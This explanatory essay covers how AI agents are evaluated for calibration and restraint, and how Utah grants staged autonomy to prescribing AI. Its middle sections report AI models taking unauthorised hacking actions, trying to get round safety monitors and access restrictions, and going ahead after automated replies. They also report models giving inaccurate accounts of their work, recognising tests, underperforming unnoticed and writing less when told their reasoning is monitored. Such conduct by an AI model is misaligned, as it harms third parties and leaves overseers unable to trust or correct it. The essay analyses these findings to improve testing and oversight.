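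Good calibration on a test may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar cases. The invented agent B scored 95.3% on a mostly routine test but got only 10% of unfamiliar cases right. If it reported 95% confidence in every answer, it would look almost perfectly calibrated on that test but be badly overconfident on unfamiliar cases, such as a Canadian supplier's dollar invoice. Testers therefore need to report calibration, like accuracy, separately for unfamiliar cases.

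### How scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model of the time for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Part of their explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling from regularities in its training text, but no regularity connects people with their birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will answer at least 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

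Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that overconfidence persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

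"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent that says it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a bad fix.

Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and their account of how leaderboards shape models rests on an argument about incentives, not an experiment. But Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Rewarding a model only for right answers improves it on the problems it practises, but often makes it less well calibrated and more prone to false answers on other kinds of problem.

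### A stated confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is

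p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guess with a 20% chance of being right had an expected score of +0.2 under ordinary marking, and now has one of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

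The shop owner's rule about stakes gives the same threshold. If a mistake loses three times what a success saves, the agent has to be right more than 75% of the time. An owner who knows roughly what mistakes cost could therefore compare agents' scores at the matching threshold.

Penalties for wrong answers aren't new, since earlier versions of the American SAT had them. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty in the question, so that a model doesn't lose marks for misjudging how much risk the examiner will accept. They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of whether models admit ignorance would be outweighed by all the tests that reward guessing. Testers could then run the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether the model answers less often, and more accurately, as the threshold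 rises.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme treats all mistakes as equally bad. It also ignores useful responses between an answer and a refusal, such as asking the owner a question. It can't correct misplaced confidence either, so agent B would still pay the Canadian invoice at t = 0.9.

Developers can use a similar rule in training. Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence c with each answer, and rewarded them with

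1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

A model loses 0.90 points for a wrong answer given at 95% confidence, but only 0.04 for one given at 20%. On average, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved both accuracy and calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the threshold rule over all values of t, after rescaling the points so that the penalties stay finite, gives the same reward.

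### What current models do when they can't do a task

Public measurements of calibration in the newest models are scarce. The nearest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model got a task that would normally need a web search, but its search tool didn't work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to report that the tool was broken ten times as often as Astra did. For another test, OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to produce misleading reports, such as a claim to have run a check that never happened, and Sol produced such reports at four times Astra's rate.

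OpenAI also used each model to replay 54,218 tasks from its staff's work, and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised milder flags, such as overstated confidence or success, on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Astra, the newer model, seems more honest about its work, but 13.6% is still a lot. None of these tests measures how the error rate changes with the share of cases the model handles.

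An agent may also recognise that it should ask for permission but not wait for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated situations where it could overstep its task. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and it sometimes noted in its private reasoning that they were automated. An owner who is asleep when the agent asks about paying an invoice would want it to wait until morning.

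### Ability without restraint

This is unsurprising if ability is separate from benevolence and integrity, as Mayer and colleagues held for people. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October because it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its assigned tasks, even though it was better at difficult ones. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

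The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it hard to balance an agent's need to push through obstacles with its need to stay inside its permitted scope. The press accounts rest on a *Wall Street Journal* report and give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was.

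If the bank's website times out, the owner wants the agent to try again, but not to split a payment into three smaller ones when the bank blocks it for exceeding the daily limit. The timeout and the block are both obstacles to finishing the job, and an agent that has learned to overcome obstacles may treat them alike. Ordinary benchmarks encourage this, because an agent that stops to ask for permission usually fails the task.

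In 2026, AISI ran a routine test of hacking ability in which the agents had live internet access. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, some directed at real people and organisations. These actions occurred in only ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

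The instructions may have been partly to blame. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some they weren't, but didn't say how the agents could use the open internet. Baier's babysitter could make the same excuse, since the parents never told him not to paint the nursery purple. Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, so its restraint has to cover cases the instructions don't mention.

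### Tests that rank the same models differently

After such incidents, AISI built a simulation to measure how often models overstep in this way. The model works on a hard hacking problem that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulate the internet, so nothing the agent does reaches a real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, usually at maximum reasoning effort. AISI also switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour in normal use.

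Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In an earlier AISI count reported in the system card, Astra overstepped in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. The gap between the two figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on which scenarios the testers include and what they count. The rate measures how a model behaves in situations chosen to tempt it, not how often it attacks anyone in ordinary work.

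OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor that had refused an action (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system while stuck on a very hard hacking problem (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |
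| Completed an unrequested attack on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. It had trained Astra to avoid cheating and unauthorised actions in general, and the results are some evidence that this training carried over to new situations. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model is safer than its old one, but that alone doesn't explain differences this large.

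The disagreement may arise because AISI's percentages count completed attacks, which take skill as well as a tendency to overstep. Another possible reason is that "restraint" covers several things. Astra may respect a barrier once it meets one, but treat anything not mentioned as allowed. OpenAI found a similar pattern in its programming work. Misbehaviour there generally came from eagerness to finish, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly prohibited was allowed. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell from 60 of 499 samples to 2 of 500.

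Astra appears to be the more restrained model in the first four rows of the table and the less restrained in the last, so a buyer who saw only some of the rows could reach either conclusion. The office tasks are the most relevant to a bookkeeping agent. They include email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

### Why a higher capability score can call for more caution

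An agent does damage by overstepping only if it oversteps and succeeds. The chance of damage on a given task is therefore

P(oversteps) × P(succeeds, if it oversteps).

Suppose an older agent oversteps on 10% of tasks but is so clumsy that it succeeds in only 1% of those cases. It does damage on 1 task in 1,000. A newer agent oversteps on only 2% of tasks but succeeds in 80% of those cases, so it does damage on 16 tasks in 1,000. The newer agent does damage 16 times as often, even though it oversteps one-fifth as often.

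These numbers are invented, but the second factor has risen quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences, which it expected no model released in 2026 to break. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the December result, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a lapse that would have failed with Sol might succeed with Astra.

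The agents had permission to attack in this test, but their score also shows what they could do if they used the same skills without permission, so the owner of a computer network could read it as a warning. For models with Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as against criminals who might use it.

The same applies to more ordinary abilities. An agent that can't operate the bank's website can't use it to send money to the wrong person. Once it can use the site, the owner will probably give it the login and, after a few good months, stop checking each payment. A better agent tends to get more access and less supervision, and both increase the harm a lapse can do.

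A more capable agent may also be better at working out what its owner would object to, and OpenAI's results suggest this sometimes happens. If P(oversteps) falls faster than P(succeeds) rises, the more capable agent is safer overall. A capability score doesn't measure P(oversteps), so a buyer who has only that score can't tell whether the risk has gone up or down.

### Evaluation awareness

Tests of restraint are generally easier to fake than tests of skill. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, it can pass a test of restraint by holding back until the test ends. Recognising a mathematics test doesn't give it the same advantage, because it still has to solve the problems.

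The newest models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. The system card reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

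A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, but behaves normally in the rest. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × real rate.

If a model oversteps its task only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and it recognises half the tests, its real rate of overstepping is twice the measured rate. If it recognises 95% of them, the real rate is 20 times the measured one. Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, because they can count only the recognition that appears in its written reasoning. They also don't know whether a model that mentions the test would have acted differently if it hadn't recognised it.

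Awareness of being tested can also make a model careless, as people are in a video game, because it believes nothing is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted faults in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its environment is simulated, the 29.2% overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then overstepped. An agent that mistakes the shop's real bank account for a test account could do the same.

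Tests of skill can also mislead, since a model could deliberately do badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without its monitors noticing. That worries people who test for dangerous abilities, because a model might be more capable than its low score suggests. It matters less to the shop owner, because an agent can't fake a correct tax return.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. For its replay of staff tasks, OpenAI took real conversations, kept everything up to the last step and had the new model continue from there. Sol was then asked to judge which version was real, and it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Astra's reasoning still mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replays, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore looked separately at tasks where neither model had mentioned one,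 and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

### How far testing and monitoring can go

Developers can, to some extent, treat restraint as another property to measure, by testing for it, training for it and watching for lapses. OpenAI's tests revealed large differences between models. These tests deserve some weight because they can stop OpenAI from releasing its own product. Their results counted against GPT-6.1 Astra even though OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it.

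Clear rules also help. In the office tasks, OpenAI gave the models a policy on when they had to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. But with the policy in place, Astra was only moderately better than Sol, and Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

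Tests mostly catch kinds of failure that someone has already seen. AISI based its simulation on real incidents, and OpenAI designed its off-limits system after its agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question". Clean results are also weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. About 300 clean checks would establish a failure rate below 1%, but about 600 would be needed if the agent recognised half of the tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them.

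Monitoring can catch some of what tests miss because it covers real work. In OpenAI's replays, the monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged task, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra used a program's secret key to read private messages without asking. A monitor that checked only the result, a repaired notification system, would have missed this.

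OpenAI's monitors therefore also read the model's written reasoning, but the system card describes a substantial decrease in how well Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less and escaped notice. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. But OpenAI warns that if later models continue the trend, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Monitors that see only actions should still catch a deleted database, but they are less likely to catch an agent that does a job badly on purpose, because that looks like an honest mistake.

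Even a monitor that works may be too slow. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A bookkeeping agent can send a payment in seconds, so to protect the shop's money, a monitor would have to hold each unusual payment until a person approved it. That would bring back some of the checking the agent was supposed to save.

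## Licences and autonomy granted in stages

Under staged autonomy, people reduce their review of an AI agent's work step by step as the agent meets stated performance thresholds. Employers usually do the same with new staff, checking everything at first and less later. An owner who approves every payment an agent makes saves little by using it, but letting the agent make all payments without approval is a risk that no test has measured well. Utah has an unusually public record of staged autonomy. AI systems there can renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, write some new ones.

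### Utah's waiver

*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The waivers come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Office can relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months if the profession's regulator agrees. The main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The state promises not to enforce certain rules against the company, which is legally less than a licence, and the Office stresses that it isn't endorsing the product.

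Doctronic, a New York start-up with a medical chatbot, was the first company to get a waiver for prescriptions. A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

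### The 99.2% claim

Doctronic's application relied on a study that the company's two founders helped write. In 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four. The company described these results in its proposal, which is Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

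The same study found that the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. In the remaining cases, about 95, the two nearly always agreed on treatment despite their different diagnoses. Different diagnoses can reasonably lead to the same treatment, since a doctor who suspects a cold and one who suspects a mild flu may both recommend rest and fluids. Matching treatment plans is therefore a fairly lenient test. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred the system's performance in 36.1% of them.

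A larger problem is that none of this tested renewals. An urgent-care clinician has to diagnose a new complaint, while a clinician renewing a prescription has to notice whether anything has changed in a patient who may have taken the same blood-pressure pill for six years and feel fine. The 99.2% is therefore evidence about a related task, and someone still had to show that the ability carries over to renewals.

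### Three phases of review

Part 3C of Schedule B was supposed to supply that evidence. It set out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

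Reviewers assess whether the renewal was appropriate and how well the system took the medication history, checked for drug interactions and asked about symptoms. The company must report how often physicians agree with the system. Part 3C lists what to measure but doesn't set a minimum rate of agreement or define what would count as failure.

The first phase was also planned with few cases for the number of medicines. The approved list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average 1.3 cases per drug. Most of those cases would probably involve a few common drugs, and many others would have none.

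The Office has since tightened this rule. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as heart drugs and eye drops. If the groups match those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second phase.

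### The early results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, and in the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a lab result. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious.

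The figures are easier to interpret as counts. Out of 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or a human decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Physicians agreed with the system's decision in 848 cases, or about 85%. They thought that 258 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the system caught 193, or 75%. In the first phase, a physician stops the 65 requests it missed, but in the second phase those requests reach the pharmacy before anyone reviews them.

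A physician can want another lab result without finding that the patient would have been harmed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

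The Office welcomes unnecessary escalations from a new system and isn't in a hurry to reduce them. That seems right, but each one takes a physician's time and makes a patient wait. A company under pressure to cut costs will want fewer escalations, and a system that escalates less will usually let more of the 65 through as well.

### Who the reviewers are

The reviewing physicians must hold a Utah licence, and they appear to work for the company. The agreement mentions Doctronic's in-house physicians, and pharmacists with concerns about a renewal can refer it to a Doctronic physician. According to the Office's FAQ, each company in the programme employs the licensed physician whose name goes on the prescriptions.

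This arrangement is common in medicine, where hospitals employ the doctors who review other doctors' work. But the reviewers' verdicts determine when the company can pay for fewer reviews. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the whole $4 fee. The company therefore gains when its reviewers agree with the system, even if nobody asks them to be lenient. The Office says it verifies the key figures itself and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

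It is also unclear how much the named physician risks. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed. But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. An injured patient could still sue. A surgeon's signature on a trainee's work is informative in large part because a surgeon who signs without looking can lose their own licence.

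Doctronic had also tried to limit lawsuits through its terms of service. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause denying any liability for malpractice and to a cap on damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. The company does carry malpractice insurance that covers the system.

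### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main argument was that each refill is a clinical decision, a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the medicine still works. It said patients who skip this review can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and somebody has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

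The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data and at future proposals. They also pointed out that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

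The reply is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April. It does little to address the board's deeper worry, because it relies on the review that later phases remove. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes this point about pilots in which human review becomes occasional once the system has passed its first cases.

The early results give some support to both Doctronic, which calls renewals routine, and the board, which calls them clinical decisions. Physicians saw no need for anything more in about three-quarters of requests, and wanted more information or a human decision in the rest. The case for automation therefore depends on whether the system can tell these two groups of requests apart, which so far it does imperfectly.

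The board did gain some influence. It set up a working group that now meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals. After doctors and pharmacists publicly raised concerns about flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, the Office also removed it and one other drug from Doctronic's list. A trial with one or two flecainide patients would probably not have revealed the problem, but people who knew the drug could see it from the list.

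### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the formula for error-free checks, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would contain about 120 mistakes.

Rare, serious harms are harder still to detect. If a harm strikes once in 5,000 cases, the chance that it appears at least once among n cases is

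1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

| Cases reviewed without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a 1-in-5,000 harm would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 22% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 95% |

A harm of this kind would more likely than not have gone undetected even after Doctronic's first two phases. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a reviewer who saw the harm would recognise it.

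If one renewal in 5,000 harms a patient, a physician who approves 20 renewals every working day would see such a case about once a year. A system that handled a million renewals a year would harm 200 people.

Evidence accumulates slowly in the third phase. If physicians review 5% of renewals, the company has to issue about 300,000 before they have reviewed 15,000. Random sampling is the right way to estimate an overall error rate, but most of the cases it selects are easy. Reviewers looking for rare harms would do better to concentrate on riskier patients, such as those with failing kidneys or ten other prescriptions. They could report that sample separately so that it doesn't distort the overall rate.

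### Whether agreement with physicians measures safety

All of these calculations count agreement with a physician as a success and disagreement as an error. This measure is convenient because a physician can give a verdict in minutes, whereas a stroke caused by the wrong prescription may take months to happen. But a physician can agree with a prescription that turns out to be harmful or disagree with one that is safe.

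The system and the physician may both be missing an important fact, because in the early results physicians judged renewals on the information that the AI system had gathered. For example, a patient who takes metformin for diabetes may feel well and answer every question truthfully even though their kidney function has declined since their last blood test. If the system recommends renewal and the physician agrees after reading its notes, the state records a success.

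Surescripts lists the medicines a patient has collected, but a full medical record would also show kidney results, a recent pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. In its memorandum, the Office concedes that such records matter most in the treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The Office still decided against making access to patients' records compulsory. Its strongest argument is that ordinary renewals aren't much better informed. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on their own files. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people who could benefit most. The Office recommended that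 Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and write down the reason when they decline both.

The memorandum's other argument, that the approved list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. Metformin is on the list in the signed agreement, and the memorandum itself names kidney results as relevant to metformin. It also calls for lab results before the system renews certain blood thinners that are on the list.

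Measuring agreement with physicians can also make a system look worse than it is, because the system is marked down when a physician asks for an unnecessary test or misses a drug interaction that the system caught. Refusing a renewal isn't automatically safe either, because people who run out of medicine can get ill. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle cites 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States from people not taking their medicines, and in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription. That estimate includes difficulties of every kind, including cost, so an AI system could remove only some of them.

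Physicians also tend to defer to a system they have seen succeed many times, which would inflate agreement as the pilot goes on. Doctronic could reduce this by having some physicians decide before seeing the recommendation. It could have others interview the patient themselves, which would reveal what the system had failed to ask.

To measure safety directly, the state would have to compare patients' outcomes. It could randomly assign willing patients to renewal by the AI system or by the usual route, then count hospital admissions and missed doses in both groups. This would show whether the system is safer or less safe than the usual route. If one patient in 1,000 came to serious harm by the usual route, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Until someone runs such a trial, agreement rates show only that the system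 makes much the same decisions as the company's doctors would from the same notes.

### Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements differ from Doctronic's. Legion Health's system renews only psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce lists conditions that send a patient straight to a human, including pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and signs of mania.

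Legion's agreement also has pass marks. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of the system's decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to more than 99%. Doctronic's 91% would have been too low for the first stage, if the state counts physician agreement the same way for both.

The first threshold allows four disagreements in 250. A system with a true agreement rate of only 97% would pass it about 13% of the time. That system would almost certainly fail the second threshold, which allows only nine disagreements in 1,000, because it would produce about 30. But those 30 patients would already have had their prescriptions by then. It might make more sense to put the stricter test first, while a physician can still prevent mistakes, although that would mean paying for more reviews before launch.

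Nolla Health went further in October 2026. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs and writes a first prescription, so it has no earlier decision by a doctor to rely on. Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions* reports that physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels.

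| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 medicines | Renew psychiatric maintenance medicines | Diagnose and treat mild to moderate acne |
| Reviewed in advance | 250 per group of medicines | 250 | 100 |
| Reviewed afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

It is reasonable that the app with the most freedom gets the least review, because the amount of evidence should depend on the harm a mistake can do, and the wrong acne cream usually causes a rash. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pregnant patients and people with weak immune systems, for whom a mistake could be more serious. Two Utah-licensed physicians do the first reviews, and the company must report any harm within 24 hours.

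Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. The company ran both tests itself, so the results from the 100 live patients are the first evidence that others can check.

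Utah seems to have learned from Doctronic. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. It also provides for data to go to outside auditors the Office has vetted, which could reduce reliance on reviewers the company pays.

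### Licensing clinical AI

Utah's agreements are temporary exceptions, each for one company. Bressman and colleagues (2025) and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) proposed a more permanent approach: licensing clinical AI. Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians, so medicine needs common standards for when they are ready to practise. He points out that medicine adopted standards for doctors to protect patients from practitioners with uneven training.

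Doctors must pass an exam and practise under supervision, and then work within a specialty. They must also renew their licence, which a board can revoke. Utah's pilot programmes already have versions of most of these safeguards, with phases in place of supervised training and a drug list in place of a specialty. A licensing system would set the same requirements for every company, so a start-up couldn't negotiate easier terms than its rivals.

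The comparison with human licensing is imperfect. An exam is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because the person has usually picked up other skills during training. Supervised practice is a better test, but a medical resident spends years at it and sees patients with many kinds of problems, whereas Doctronic's first phase could end after 250 prescriptions in a medication group.

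An AI system's mistakes are also less independent than those of a group of doctors. Suppose that 1,000 doctors and one AI system have the same error rate. Each doctor has different weaknesses, so their errors are scattered among many kinds of patient. The system's errors may all fall on people who take the same two drugs. That is worse for those people, but it makes the pattern easier to find, and one correction can fix it everywhere, which is faster than correcting 1,000 doctors.

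The threat of losing a licence also works differently for an AI model. It makes doctors careful because carelessness could end their careers, but a model has no career, so the threat has to reach the company instead. Licensing would help only if it made clear who is accountable when an AI system's mistakes injure a patient. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found Utah's contract with Doctronic unclear on this point.

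Some critics, including John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, think AI tools shouldn't try to practise medicine autonomously at all. His members' incomes are at stake, but that doesn't mean he is wrong. Still, any case for a total ban has to take into account what many patients get now, which is either no refill or one that a doctor approves in seconds.

### Autonomy certificates

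Most agents don't work in licensed professions. For agents in general, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed autonomy certificates in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a choice that designers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A very able agent can still have to ask before every step. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- An *operator* makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help.
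- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with it.
- A *consultant* lets the agent lead and answers its questions.
- An *approver* gives permission only for risky steps or when the agent is stuck.
- An *observer* watches and can switch the agent off.

A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy a particular agent may have in a particular setting. An outside body would set that level based on evidence from the developer. In Utah, the reviewing physician is an approver in the first phase and little more than an observer in the third.

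Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring the right level of autonomy by finding how little human involvement an agent needs to reach a required score. Suppose a shop's bookkeeping agent gets 88% of payments right alone, 96% when it can ask the owner questions, and 99.5% when the owner approves every payment to a new account. An owner who needs 99% would certify it only for the third arrangement. This is more useful than a single score because it measures the agent and the owner working together, as they will in the shop. The result still depends on the test resembling the shop's payments and on the owner reading requests before approving them.

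### What a certificate has to name

Commercial pilots have to qualify separately for each type of large aircraft they fly. A certificate for an AI agent needs to be at least as specific, because seemingly minor changes can alter what the agent does.

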